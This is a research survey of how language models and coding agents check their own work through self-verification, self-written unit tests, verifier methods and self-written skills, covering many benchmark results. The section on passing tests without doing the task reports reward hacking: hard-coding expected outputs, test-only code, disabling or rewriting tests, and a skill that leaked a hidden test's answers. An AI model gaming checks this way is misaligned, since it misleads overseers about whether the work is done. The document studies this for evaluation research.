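The main task was a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, in which each person either always tells the truth (a knight) or always lies (a knave). Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had said something false, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Every puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

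The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. A solution counted as good if the share of favourable verdicts reached a threshold, such as 60%, and as bad if the share of unfavourable verdicts did. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the model to prefer the good solutions to the bad ones. In a second version, the model also revised its solutions after giving itself feedback, and each training pair consisted of a rejected solution and its accepted revision. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved two to eight.

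| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 4B model gained 9.7 points from judging its own answers, 62% of the 15.6 points it could gain from the answer key. The smallest model gained almost nothing from its own judgement, and when it revised its work, it often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. With revision, the 12B model got 87% of the gain from the answer key, and the remaining difference of 0.8 points is within the noise.

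The comparison somewhat favours self-judgement in two ways. The figures for own verdicts without revision are the best of four thresholds, and a developer without outside answers could not have been sure of picking the best one. The other three thresholds made the 1B model worse than before. The answer-key runs also involved no revision, which might have improved their results, so the near tie at 12B does not show that the model's verdicts were almost perfect.

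Further training widened the difference for the 4B model. After a second stage, on puzzles with four or five people, it reached 44.8% with its own verdicts and 53.3% with the answer key. It also reached 53.3% with its own verdicts in the first stage and the answer key in the second, so using the key in the first stage had added nothing. In the opposite order, it reached at most 48.0%. If that pattern holds for other tasks, a developer with few outside checks should save them for the later, harder stages of training.

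Outside these puzzles, the gains were small. Qi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open scientific questions. Gemma 3 4B rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a set of 500 competition problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. There was no answer key to compare with, so weak judgement may not be the only reason for the small gains. The prompts also differ from the test questions.

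Qi and colleagues also found that training a model on its own verdicts made its first attempt right more often but hardly changed its chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts. This suggests that the model learned to favour good solutions it could already find and learned few new ones.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models can often recognise a fact they cannot produce, whereas Song and colleagues' trivia result might suggest that models check facts no better than they recall them. Davidson's team invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. At intervals they asked the models to supply the missing item and to judge both the true statement and a false version of it.

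The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge statements declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Davidson and colleagues then changed the answer to each fact and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but they judged both the new answer and the old one to be correct.

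That last finding suggests a particular risk for skill libraries. An agent that judges a stored procedure from memory might approve one written for an old version of a program, even if it would write a new one correctly.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in much larger models. They asked the models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. More reasoning effort made it more likely to accept both true and false statements, but did not improve its judgement overall.

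If GPT-5.4 judged its own answers equally well, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the false scores in this test. A model already considers its own wrong answers likely, so they are probably harder for it to reject. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could filter their own samples, and the near-zero gains on trivia in Song and colleagues' older models are a reason to be cautious about assuming they can.

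### Strengthening the judge

Three methods have considerably improved models' judgement of their own answers, and all of them bring in information that the model did not generate. The table shows how much of the possible improvement from one ordinary answer to perfect selection, which means always picking the best of the model's answers, each method achieves.

| Method | Outside information | One answer | With the method | Perfect selection | Shortfall removed |
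|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 33 other models, and correct labels for 1% of the data | 68.4 | 87.7 | 91.9 | 82% |
| Self-trained verification, hardest science questions | Reference solutions and correct answers, in training only | 1.5 | 21.0 | Not measured | Unknown |
| VeriHarness, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Source files and human-written checking skills | 47.2 | 51.6 | 62.7 | 28% |
| VeriHarness, Claude Opus 4.8 | Source files and human-written checking skills | 49.6 | 53.7 | 63.1 | 30% |

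The percentages don't show which method is better, because the tasks differ. Weaver chose among short answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, while VeriHarness chose among reports and spreadsheets that each contained many claims.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times, then used a method called Weaver to pool the verdicts of 33 judges and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1% accuracy, hardly better than taking the first answer. Weaver does better because it gives more weight to the more accurate judges and drops the worst ones.

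Weaver can estimate its judges' accuracy with very few correct answers to compare against. If two judges make mistakes independently, how often they agree depends on how accurate each one is. With enough judges, Weaver can therefore estimate each one's accuracy from the agreement rates. It uses the labelled 1% of the data to estimate roughly how often the answers are right. The judges aren't fully independent in practice, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of each additional judge partly to errors that the judges share on hard questions.

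In the same experiment, self-verification, which uses no other models as judges, changed none of the four benchmark scores by more than 0.6 points. Weaver therefore shows how much a panel of other models can add, but not how much a model could gain by judging alone.

**Self-trained verification.** A model that misses an error in its own solution can often find it when given a correct solution to compare with. Wu and Raghunathan used this to train a verifier. They gave one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and trained a second copy to produce the same feedback without seeing it. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts. Training therefore requires both reference solutions and known answers, but the finished verifier works without either.

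In the test, Qwen3-8B solved a problem and revised its solution after each rejection by the verifier, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that the model had originally solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8% without a verifier. On the hardest science questions, the gain was much larger, from 1.5% to 21.0%.

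The untrained verifier's scores kept rising from round to round, but the solutions did not become more accurate. Training the verifier only to give the right verdict helped little, so most of the benefit seems to depend on learning to explain what is wrong. In a separate test, Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts and varied only the explanations. The trained verifier's explanations still gave 3.2 points more than the untrained verifier's.

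They also tried a version without reference solutions, in which the solver trained inside the loop on its own feedback. Its accuracy after 20 rounds was 39.4%, compared with 30.4% before this training and 43.3% when the trained verifier gave the feedback. This is close to self-improvement from self-judgement, but training still rewarded the model's revisions based on whether the final answer matched the known one.

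**VeriHarness.** Zhang and colleagues helped models check their own answers without changing the models themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at tasks such as writing a banking memo or completing a business spreadsheet. Each model then examined its own attempts with access to the task's source files, tools for running code and written instructions on common faults.

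In the paper's worked example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts use a figure of 100 million from a draft report, and a third uses 120 million from the final report, so a majority vote would pick the wrong figure. One part of VeriHarness investigates such disagreements, and it finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft. A second part checks for errors in what the attempts agree on. All three attempts give the figure in dollars, but this part finds that the source uses euros.

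Agreement between attempts was weak evidence of correctness in real tasks too. In one benchmark of professional work, when all ten of Opus's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

With the same files and tools but without the two-part procedure and written instructions, the models achieved only about half of the full gain. Having the model judge the attempts without this help raised the average by 0.1 points for Gemini and 1.0 for Opus. When VeriHarness could also correct the attempt it had chosen, the averages rose to 53.4 and 56.1. Those two scores could exceed what perfect selection would achieve, because a corrected report can be better than any of the ten originals.

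The remaining weakness is errors that all the attempts share. On tasks where all ten of Opus's attempts gave the same answer, selection gained only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 where they differed. The part of VeriHarness that challenges agreement never rejected a value that all the attempts had right. But it missed many shared errors, and in about 70% of these misses it checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

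Zhang and colleagues then had Opus write its own checking skills, so that an agent built the checker too. Starting with no skills, Opus read reports of its failures, proposed new instructions and kept a new set if it scored at least as well as the old one on development tasks. On tasks held back for testing, the resulting skills added 11.0 points on the professional benchmark and 5.7 on a spreadsheet benchmark. They also beat skills written by people. Among the lessons Opus recorded in both cases was that a recalculation matching the other attempts does not confirm that they are right.

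This is a clear case of an agent extending its own ability to check. The benchmark's grader made this possible by showing Opus which parts of its work had failed and supplying the scores used to decide which skills to keep. Opus could use the finished skills on new tasks without the grader.

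## Experiments on code checked by given and self-written tests

A model that writes a program can run it as well as read it. An interpreter carries out each instruction as written, so its output accurately shows what the program did, however plausible the code looked. In terms of Guo and colleagues' bound, running the code adds evidence, while rereading it does not.

Running a program is enough to expose some faults, such as a crash or an infinite loop. But most faults let the program finish and return a result, which then has to be checked. A unit test does this for one case by pairing an input with its expected output.

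In software engineering, the test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues survey ways to automate this judgement, including formal specifications. They point out that without automation a person has to make it. Testers use "oracle" more loosely than the definition given earlier allows. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as useful heuristics that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The tests a model writes for itself are fallible oracles of this kind.

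### Two ways for a test to be wrong

HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, includes a function called `can_arrange`. It has to return the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the number just before it, or −1 if there is none. Python counts positions from 0. Suppose a model misreads "last" as "first" and writes this:

```python
def can_arrange(arr):
    for i in range(1, len(arr)):
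        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            return i
    return -1
```

For the list [1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6], the correct answer is 4, because the 3 at position 4 is the last number to follow a larger one. The function returns 2. If the same model writes a test for this list, it will probably make the same mistake and give 2 as the expected output. The wrong program would then pass, and a correct one would fail. When a wrong program passes, it is called a false pass, the testing equivalent of a false acceptance.

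Suppose another model interprets the task correctly and writes a correct function, which returns 4. To write the test, it has to work out the answer without running any code. It counts from 1 instead of 0 and expects 5, so the correct function fails. A false failure like this can do lasting damage if the model treats the test as correct and changes its code until it returns 5.

Writing a test's expected output means solving one instance of the problem by hand, so if the problem is hard for a model, the test may well be hard too. One wrong test is enough to fail a correct program, and the chance of having one grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, six tests are all right only 53% of the time.

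### Reflexion's tests

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of error in an early agent built on GPT-4. For each exercise, the agent wrote up to six unit tests and a program. If the program failed the tests, the agent wrote a short explanation of what went wrong and tried again. Once the program passed its own tests, the agent submitted it to be judged by the benchmark's hidden tests. The exercises came from HumanEval, MBPP (another set of basic Python problems), and Rust versions of both.

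| Exercises | One attempt | With Reflexion | Right when own tests passed | Right when own tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 99% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 87% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 84% | 51% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 84% | 59% |

The agent got worse only on MBPP in Python, where its tests were least informative. Of the programs that passed them, 84% were correct, only slightly more than the 80% for a single unchecked attempt. More than half of the programs that failed were also correct. On HumanEval in Python, the starting accuracy was the same, but only about 1% of the programs that passed were wrong. The agent's accuracy there rose by 11 points.

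Shinn and colleagues consider false failures less harmful than false passes. An agent that sees a false failure may notice that the test is wrong and leave the code alone, whereas a false pass makes it submit a wrong program immediately. The MBPP figures can't show which error does more harm, because both were more common on that benchmark.

They also tested the agent with parts removed on the 50 hardest Rust exercises. With tests but no written explanation of the failures, accuracy stayed at the baseline of 60%. With explanations but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. With both, accuracy rose to 68%. Each of these 8-point differences is only four programs, however.

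### Repair with correct verdicts

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) examined whether correct tests are enough to make a model good at fixing its own code. They gave models the full set of tests that decided success, so every verdict was correct by the experiment's standard. They compared repair with writing new programs from scratch and testing each one, allowing the same number of programs in both cases.

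Repair often did little or no better than fresh attempts. On APPS, a collection of harder programming problems, GPT-4 did best when it started from many different programs. Its success rate was 1.05 times that of fresh attempts when it made ten first attempts and repaired each once, but only 0.97 times when it made two first attempts and repaired each ten times.

The weak point in self-repair was diagnosing the faults. The researchers asked 16 human programmers to explain the faults in 40 failing programs written by GPT-4, with two explanations per program. GPT-4 then tried to repair the programs using either these explanations or its own. With its own, 33.3% of the repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. This agrees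 with Wu and Raghunathan's finding that explanations matter even when the verdicts are perfect.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer results look more favourable. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) tested seven models on three Python benchmarks. One round of Self-Debug, in which a model revises its program using feedback from running it, raised the score in 16 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations and lowered it in none. Every revision started from the same first program as the comparison, so luck in the first attempt can't explain the gains.

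### Given and self-written tests side by side

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied both given and self-written tests in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. They ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. Each model wrote a program, then revised it after receiving feedback from tests.

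Self-debugging worked when the feedback came from the benchmarks' own tests. With self-written tests, it did poorly on HumanEval and MBPP, where the results were sometimes worse than the models' first attempts, but it showed some promise on LiveCodeBench. This is odd, because the LiveCodeBench problems are harder and models are presumably worse at writing tests for them. Chen, Tao and colleagues attribute the poor results to the bias that self-written tests introduce, and one of their examples is a false failure on `can_arrange`.

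The same tests could help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. Suppose, for example, that a model's tests fail 20% of correct programs and 80% of incorrect ones, and that revising the programs that fail fixes 30% of the incorrect ones and breaks 30% of the correct ones.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first attempts, out of 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Correct programs that fail | 18 | 6 |
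| Incorrect programs that fail | 8 | 56 |
| Programs broken by revision | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Programs fixed by revision | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| Net change | −3 | +15 |

On the easy problems, more than two thirds of the test failures are false because so few of the programs are incorrect, while on the hard ones nine in ten are real. Actual gains on hard problems would be smaller than the table shows, since both the tests and the repairs would be worse there. Even so, the better an agent already is at a task, the more accurate its tests must be before it should act on a failure.

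The feedback in these runs showed, after execution, whether the program's final output matched the expected one. Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried feedback from inside the execution, showing the model the values of variables at intermediate points in a run on a test input. The model had to judge from this trace whether the program was behaving correctly, without a verdict based on an expected output. This reduced the bias from faulty tests and improved the code.

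The two `can_arrange` mistakes suggest why traces help and where they would stop helping. With a trace, the model that miscounted the expected position would no longer have a wrong number to compare against, and it would see its correct function working properly. The model that misread "last" as "first" would see its loop stop at position 2 and find nothing wrong, because a trace accurately records what the code did but the model must still judge what the code should have done.

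### Tests in real repositories

A bug report in a large code base may leave much more to interpretation than the precise description of a short exercise, and the harm from poor tests is easier to see. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) studied this in *TDFlow*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other issues from open-source Python projects. Their system, also called TDFlow, proposes a change to the code, runs the tests, examines each failure with a debugger and tries again. It needs reproduction tests, which should fail on the existing code and pass once the issue is fixed.

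TDFlow solved 94.3% of the issues when people had written the tests, at an average cost of $1.01 per issue. With tests written by Claude 4 Sonnet, it solved 68.0% at an average of $4.12 per issue. GPT-5 wrote the fixes in both cases, so the second set of tests was model-written but not strictly self-written.

Han and colleagues then checked the model-written tests against the project's actual fix. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the issues for which all of the new tests were valid, meaning that they failed before the fix and passed after it. They conclude that it doesn't matter who writes a test as long as it reproduces the problem, and that writing such tests is the main remaining obstacle.

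The 26-point difference probably overstates the effect of checking alone. The human-written tests were the same ones that graded the result, and TDFlow could read their source code, so it could learn from them what to build as well as whether it had succeeded. The 93.3% figure is affected by selection, because a model is more likely to write valid tests for issues that are clear and easy to solve. TDFlow also could not correct a test after writing it, so a bad test misdirected all the work that followed.

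Agents that can ignore their own tests seem to depend on them much less. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on the same 500 issues, using a simple harness that leaves testing up to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for almost every issue and solved 63.4%.

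Such comparisons between models mix testing habits with general ability, so the researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the model fixed. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write test files, it began doing so on 93% of the issues. It solved 359 issues with either prompt, although 27 of the 359 were different. When they told Kimi not to write tests, it solved 13 fewer issues and used about half as many input tokens (pieces of text the model reads). DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer and used a third fewer tokens. None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant, but Kimi's results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

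These runs don't show that checking is useless, because the agents could still run the project's existing tests, which people had written, and could try out code without saving it as a test file. Their test files also differed from the tests in TDFlow. Opus's files contained about 20 statements per issue that printed a value and only 5 that compared a value with a requirement, and prints outnumbered comparisons for all five models that wrote enough files to analyse. The agents ran code largely to see what it did, much like the models that read traces in the study by Chen, Tao and colleagues. An agent can easily reconsider a wrong guess about a printed value, whereas TDFlow had to keep working towards a test even when the test was wrong.

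### Training a model to write better tests

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write reliable tests and to use them. The models alternate between writing a program and testing it, and each new attempt uses the results of the previous tests. They trained on 11,151 competition problems with known solutions and earned a reward for the share of their tests that the known solution passed.

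That reward has a loophole, since a test so easy that any program passes it is also valid. The training scheme therefore also rewards tests for improvement in the next version of the program. Programs earn no reward for the validity of the tests that follow them, which removes the incentive to write trivial code that is easy to test.

During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. On LiveCodeBench, the better of the two trained models solved 36.9% of problems with its first program and 42.4% after up to 19 turns of testing and revision, although training used at most three turns. An otherwise similar model trained only to write programs solved 36.5%, so almost all of the advantage came from testing and revision rather than better first attempts.

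The loop also broke only 0.2% of the programs that were right at first, while fixing 10.6% of those that were wrong. When another model trained purely as a critic guided the revisions of a similar-sized model, it broke 0.7% and fixed 3.4%. False failures had undone much of the benefit of self-written tests for the untrained models on easy exercises, but in this loop they almost never led to a broken program.

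This is good evidence that self-written tests can become a useful check, but their reliability came from outside the model, because training used known solutions to remove every invalid test. After training, the model treats all of its own tests as valid. Even when its tests were valid, it judged programs correctly only a little over 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues also did not test the model on tasks like those in SWE-bench, where the specification is often unclear.

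Other projects train separate models to write the code and the tests. *RM -RF* (2026) describes two of them. In UTRL, one model learns to write tests that expose bugs in the other's code, while the other learns to pass those tests. In CURE, the two models learn from each other without any known correct programs. *Code-A1* (2026) also trains a code model and a test model as adversaries. Competition should discourage easy tests, because a test-writer gains nothing from a test that every program passes. But competition may not correct a misreading that both models share. If both take "last" to mean "first", the tests and the programs will agree, and only an outside reference can reveal the error.

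### Passing the tests without doing the task

The false passes described so far were unintentional. A model can also exploit a sound test, so that the interpreter correctly reports that every test passed even though the code doesn't solve the problem. For instance, the model can hard-code the expected output, add code that runs only during tests, or switch the tests off.

Han and colleagues had three software engineers read 800 TDFlow runs with human-written tests to see how often this happened. They found seven cases, just under 1%, and counted them all as failures. The rate is low partly because TDFlow blocks changes to the test folders, limits what the model can see and repeatedly reminds it to solve the underlying issue. The count excludes genuine attempts at the task that fail only in situations no test covers.

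*Building to the Test* (2026) argues more generally that coding agents deliver what people check rather than what they asked for. On that view, hard-coded answers are only the most visible result, because an agent working towards a set of tests has little reason to get anything else right. People can limit this by hiding some of the tests from the agent. If the agent writes all of its own tests, none are hidden from it, and over a long run it may be able to rewrite them.

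## Benchmarks of skills that agents write for themselves

Researchers usually judge skills by how many tasks an agent completes with and without them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare skills written by agents with skills written by people. Its June 2026 version has 87 tasks, such as finding the river stations most at risk of flooding or comparing a hedge fund's holdings between quarters. The researchers estimate that 81 of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. When the agent finishes, a fixed test script that it could not see checks the result, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds.

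The human-written skills came from public collections or from the contributors' own experience. Reviewers rejected any that revealed a task's file names, numbers or expected outputs. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the flood task, agents without skills improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies and the functions for fitting it, agents passed 68.5% of the time.

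| Domain | Gain in points | Without skills | With human-written skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
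| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Reviewers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the best-rated quarter of those available, so an agent with a typical skill from a public collection would probably gain less.

### Writing a skill without solving the task

Li and colleagues also had three systems write their own skills, in two sessions per task. In the first, a "creator" agent received the task's instructions and files and a guide from Anthropic on writing skills, but not the human-written skills. They prompted it not to solve the task directly, and to inspect the environment only enough to understand the general workflow. In the second session, a fresh "solver" agent attempted the task with the new skills but without the creator's reasoning.

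| System | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the three systems' pass rates by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points, while human-written skills raised them by 18.2, 19.7 and 24.8 points. A few of the 261 runs per system with self-written skills are missing, but even if all the missing runs had succeeded, the pass rates would still have fallen by about 7, 10 and 8 points. Claude Code ran at a higher effort setting with its own skills than without any, so too little computation is unlikely to explain its drop.

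This protocol gave the solver whatever the creator wrote, without first screening it. The prompt also discouraged the creator from trying the task with the skill, which is the obvious way to test it. The result therefore applies to skills written with little checking. CoEvoSkills, which adds checks on the same benchmark, gives better evidence of what the checks contribute.

### What went wrong in the runs

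Li and colleagues read a small number of runs closely to find out why the self-written skills did so badly. In 10 of 12 runs on Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the new skills. This failure of retrieval, rather than of checking, explains why the skills didn't help.

Low use of the skills doesn't explain why the scores fell, because a solver that ignores its skills is in much the same position as one that has none. If only a sixth of all runs had used the skills and every one of those had failed, Codex would have dropped from 46.8% to 39.0%, and Gemini CLI would have dropped to 30.0%. They actually dropped to 35.5% and 24.5%. Either solvers used the skills more often in the unaudited runs, or something else in the set-up lowered their scores.

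On Claude Code, the creator and the solver shared a single run, so writing skills could use up the room for doing the task. In a task to export a 3D scene to a standard file format, the creator produced a correct file and verified it, but saved it only in a temporary folder, following the instruction not to solve the task. The run then ended while the creator was still writing the skill, so the verified file went unused because of the protocol.

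Checking looks more important in the runs where a solver relied on a faulty skill. One task required calculating the mass of an object in a 3D scan. The self-written skill included a "critical gotcha" that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and its script applied a conversion factor of 1,000. Two solvers ran the script without questioning it. They got every other step right but reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The human-written skill includes a warning against this assumption.

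Ten days after these runs, however, the maintainers changed the benchmark's test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The hidden test may therefore have rejected a defensible answer, so the most vivid example of a bad skill may be partly due to a flawed test. Running the script more carefully wouldn't have shown which unit was right, because it runs equally well in both.

A task on measuring vital signs by radar is a cleaner example. The human-written skill checks the result in several ways, including a cross-check by a second method. The self-written skill instead uses one script, which accepted such a wide range of answers as plausible that it failed to flag its own implausible output.

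The best result for a self-written skill came from leaked answers. On a task about keeping a web page's layout stable, Claude Code always passed with its own skill and never with the human-written one. It had written the skill after working in the environment of the same task it was later tested on. The skill named the faulty components and listed every page element that the hidden test checks, so most of it would have been useless on a different web page.

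Li and colleagues chose these runs because the differences between conditions were extreme, so the audit can't show how often each problem occurs. The counts are also hard to reconcile, because the paper gives 12 as both the size of the whole audit and the number of runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, yet it describes Claude Code runs too.

Skills can also do harm when their content is correct. Human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better method the agent would have chosen by default. Tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7 points on average. A gate that checked only whether a skill's content was correct would accept all of these skills.

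### Skills written from documents and descriptions

In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that generated skills had almost no effect on average, whereas SkillsBench showed a loss. In their benchmark, SkillGenBench, one model turns a code repository or a long document into skills, and a fixed agent running MiniMax-2.5 uses them on 187 tasks. The researchers combined five skill-writing methods with six models.

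Without skills, the agent solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks, with three tries at each. With skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on repository tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on document tasks. Only SkillSeekers beat the agent's no-skills score on both sets of tasks. The margin of error for each combination of method and model is about 5 points, so most of these differences could be noise.

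Working skills for these tasks do exist. When Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark, they generated a reference skill for each task and revised it using the results of test cases. They reworked or replaced any task that still couldn't be solved with its skill. This suggests that feedback from tests makes a large difference, although a skill revised against a task's own tests may simply contain the answers.

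The failures also differ in how easily an agent could have caught them. On repository tasks, 53% of failures involved runtime errors or missing dependencies, and a trial run in the right environment should expose many of these. On tasks about the rules of a particular field, 44% of failures came from misapplied rules or states and 37% from wrong numbers or formulas, and a script with a wrong formula usually runs without raising an error.

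In *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 10.2% of the tests without skills and 74.5% with human-written skills. With skills written by six models, it passed between 27% and 31% on average, depending on the method of writing them. The average was 30.4% even when a model wrote the skills in one pass, with no trial or feedback.

The effect went in the opposite direction, which is surprising because 17 of the 20 tasks are adapted from SkillsBench. One likely reason is that Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill. If an agent passes only 10% of the time, a bad skill can't lower its score much, whereas Codex started at 47% on SkillsBench.

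The results by category fit this explanation. The agent's best starting scores were 28% in information retrieval and 17% in file and command-line utilities. With model-written skills, it scored 24% to 33% in information retrieval and 4% to 15% in utilities, so it gained little or got worse. However, each of these categories has only two tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether repeated revision helps. On three office tasks, Sonnet 4.6 revised its skills over four rounds. When it reviewed only its own attempts, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. When it could ask a "teacher" model questions after failed attempts, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round. But the teacher could read the human-written skills, so it supplied knowledge as well as a check. Across all 20 tasks and six models that wrote skills, the teacher's help gave no advantage, averaging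 27.5% compared with 31.1% for self-review.

### Skills written from experience

An agent has better material for writing a skill if it has attempted similar tasks and knows which attempts succeeded. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected records of attempts and their outcomes from six models in five domains, including household tasks in a simulator, spreadsheets and software repair. Five models then condensed each set of records into a skill, and the model that had produced the records used it on new tasks. The skill was part of the prompt, so the agent couldn't overlook it the way the SkillsBench solvers did.

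Skills raised the score in 75% of the 150 combinations and lowered it in 25%. They lowered it in 13% of combinations for both spreadsheets and software repair, and in 47% for the household tasks. Being good at a task didn't make a model good at writing skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on spreadsheets, but its skills gave the smallest average gain there.

In 25 of the combinations, the same model wrote and used the skill. Scores rose in 19 of these, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1, with an average gain of 2.4 points. Agents can therefore write useful skills for themselves without a gate, at least when they get outside feedback on which of their attempts worked. Pools that contained only failed attempts produced the worst skills.

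*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the library develop over time. The benchmark, also known as SkillFlow-Bench, has 166 tasks in 20 families, and the tasks in a family share an underlying workflow. An agent starts each family without skills. After every task it receives written feedback, based on the benchmark's checks, about what was missing or wrong, and it can then add, change or delete skills. The table shows 6 of the 11 models.

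| Model | Completed without skills | Completed with own skills | Change in points | Tasks on which it used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | +8.4 | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | +6.6 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4% | 55.4% | +6.0 | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 56.0% | +0.6 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 0.0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | −6.0 | 85% |

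Of the other five, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 3.6 and 2.4 points, while MiniMax M2.7 and two Qwen models each lost 0.6, equivalent to one task. All 11 models had feedback from an outside check, so such feedback is not enough by itself to ensure a gain. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all the models could write skills, but they differed in their ability to recognise and repair a wrong one. An uncorrected error tended to carry over to later tasks in the same family. The weaker models often added a new skill after almost every task, while Opus 4.6 finished each family with about one skill, which it had revised repeatedly.

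A later benchmark suggests that the gains may not come from the skills themselves. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models work through 100 tasks in each of five domains, with feedback after each task. The models did better than when they started every task from scratch in 14 of the 15 pairings of model and domain. For two of the models and three of the domains, the researchers also tested a version that kept the earlier work and feedback in view but stored no skills. The average score was 46.5% from scratch, 56.8% with skills and 56.9% with only the history.

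SkillFlow made a similar comparison and found the opposite. Opus 4.6 completed 51.0% of SkillFlow's tasks when it could see its full history, far fewer than with skills and fewer than with neither. GPT-5.3 Codex's results with skills also varied, falling 6 points on SkillFlow but improving in all five domains of ContinualSkillBench. Whether a model benefits from its own skills evidently depends heavily on the tasks and the set-up.

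### Judging a skill by its use or its text

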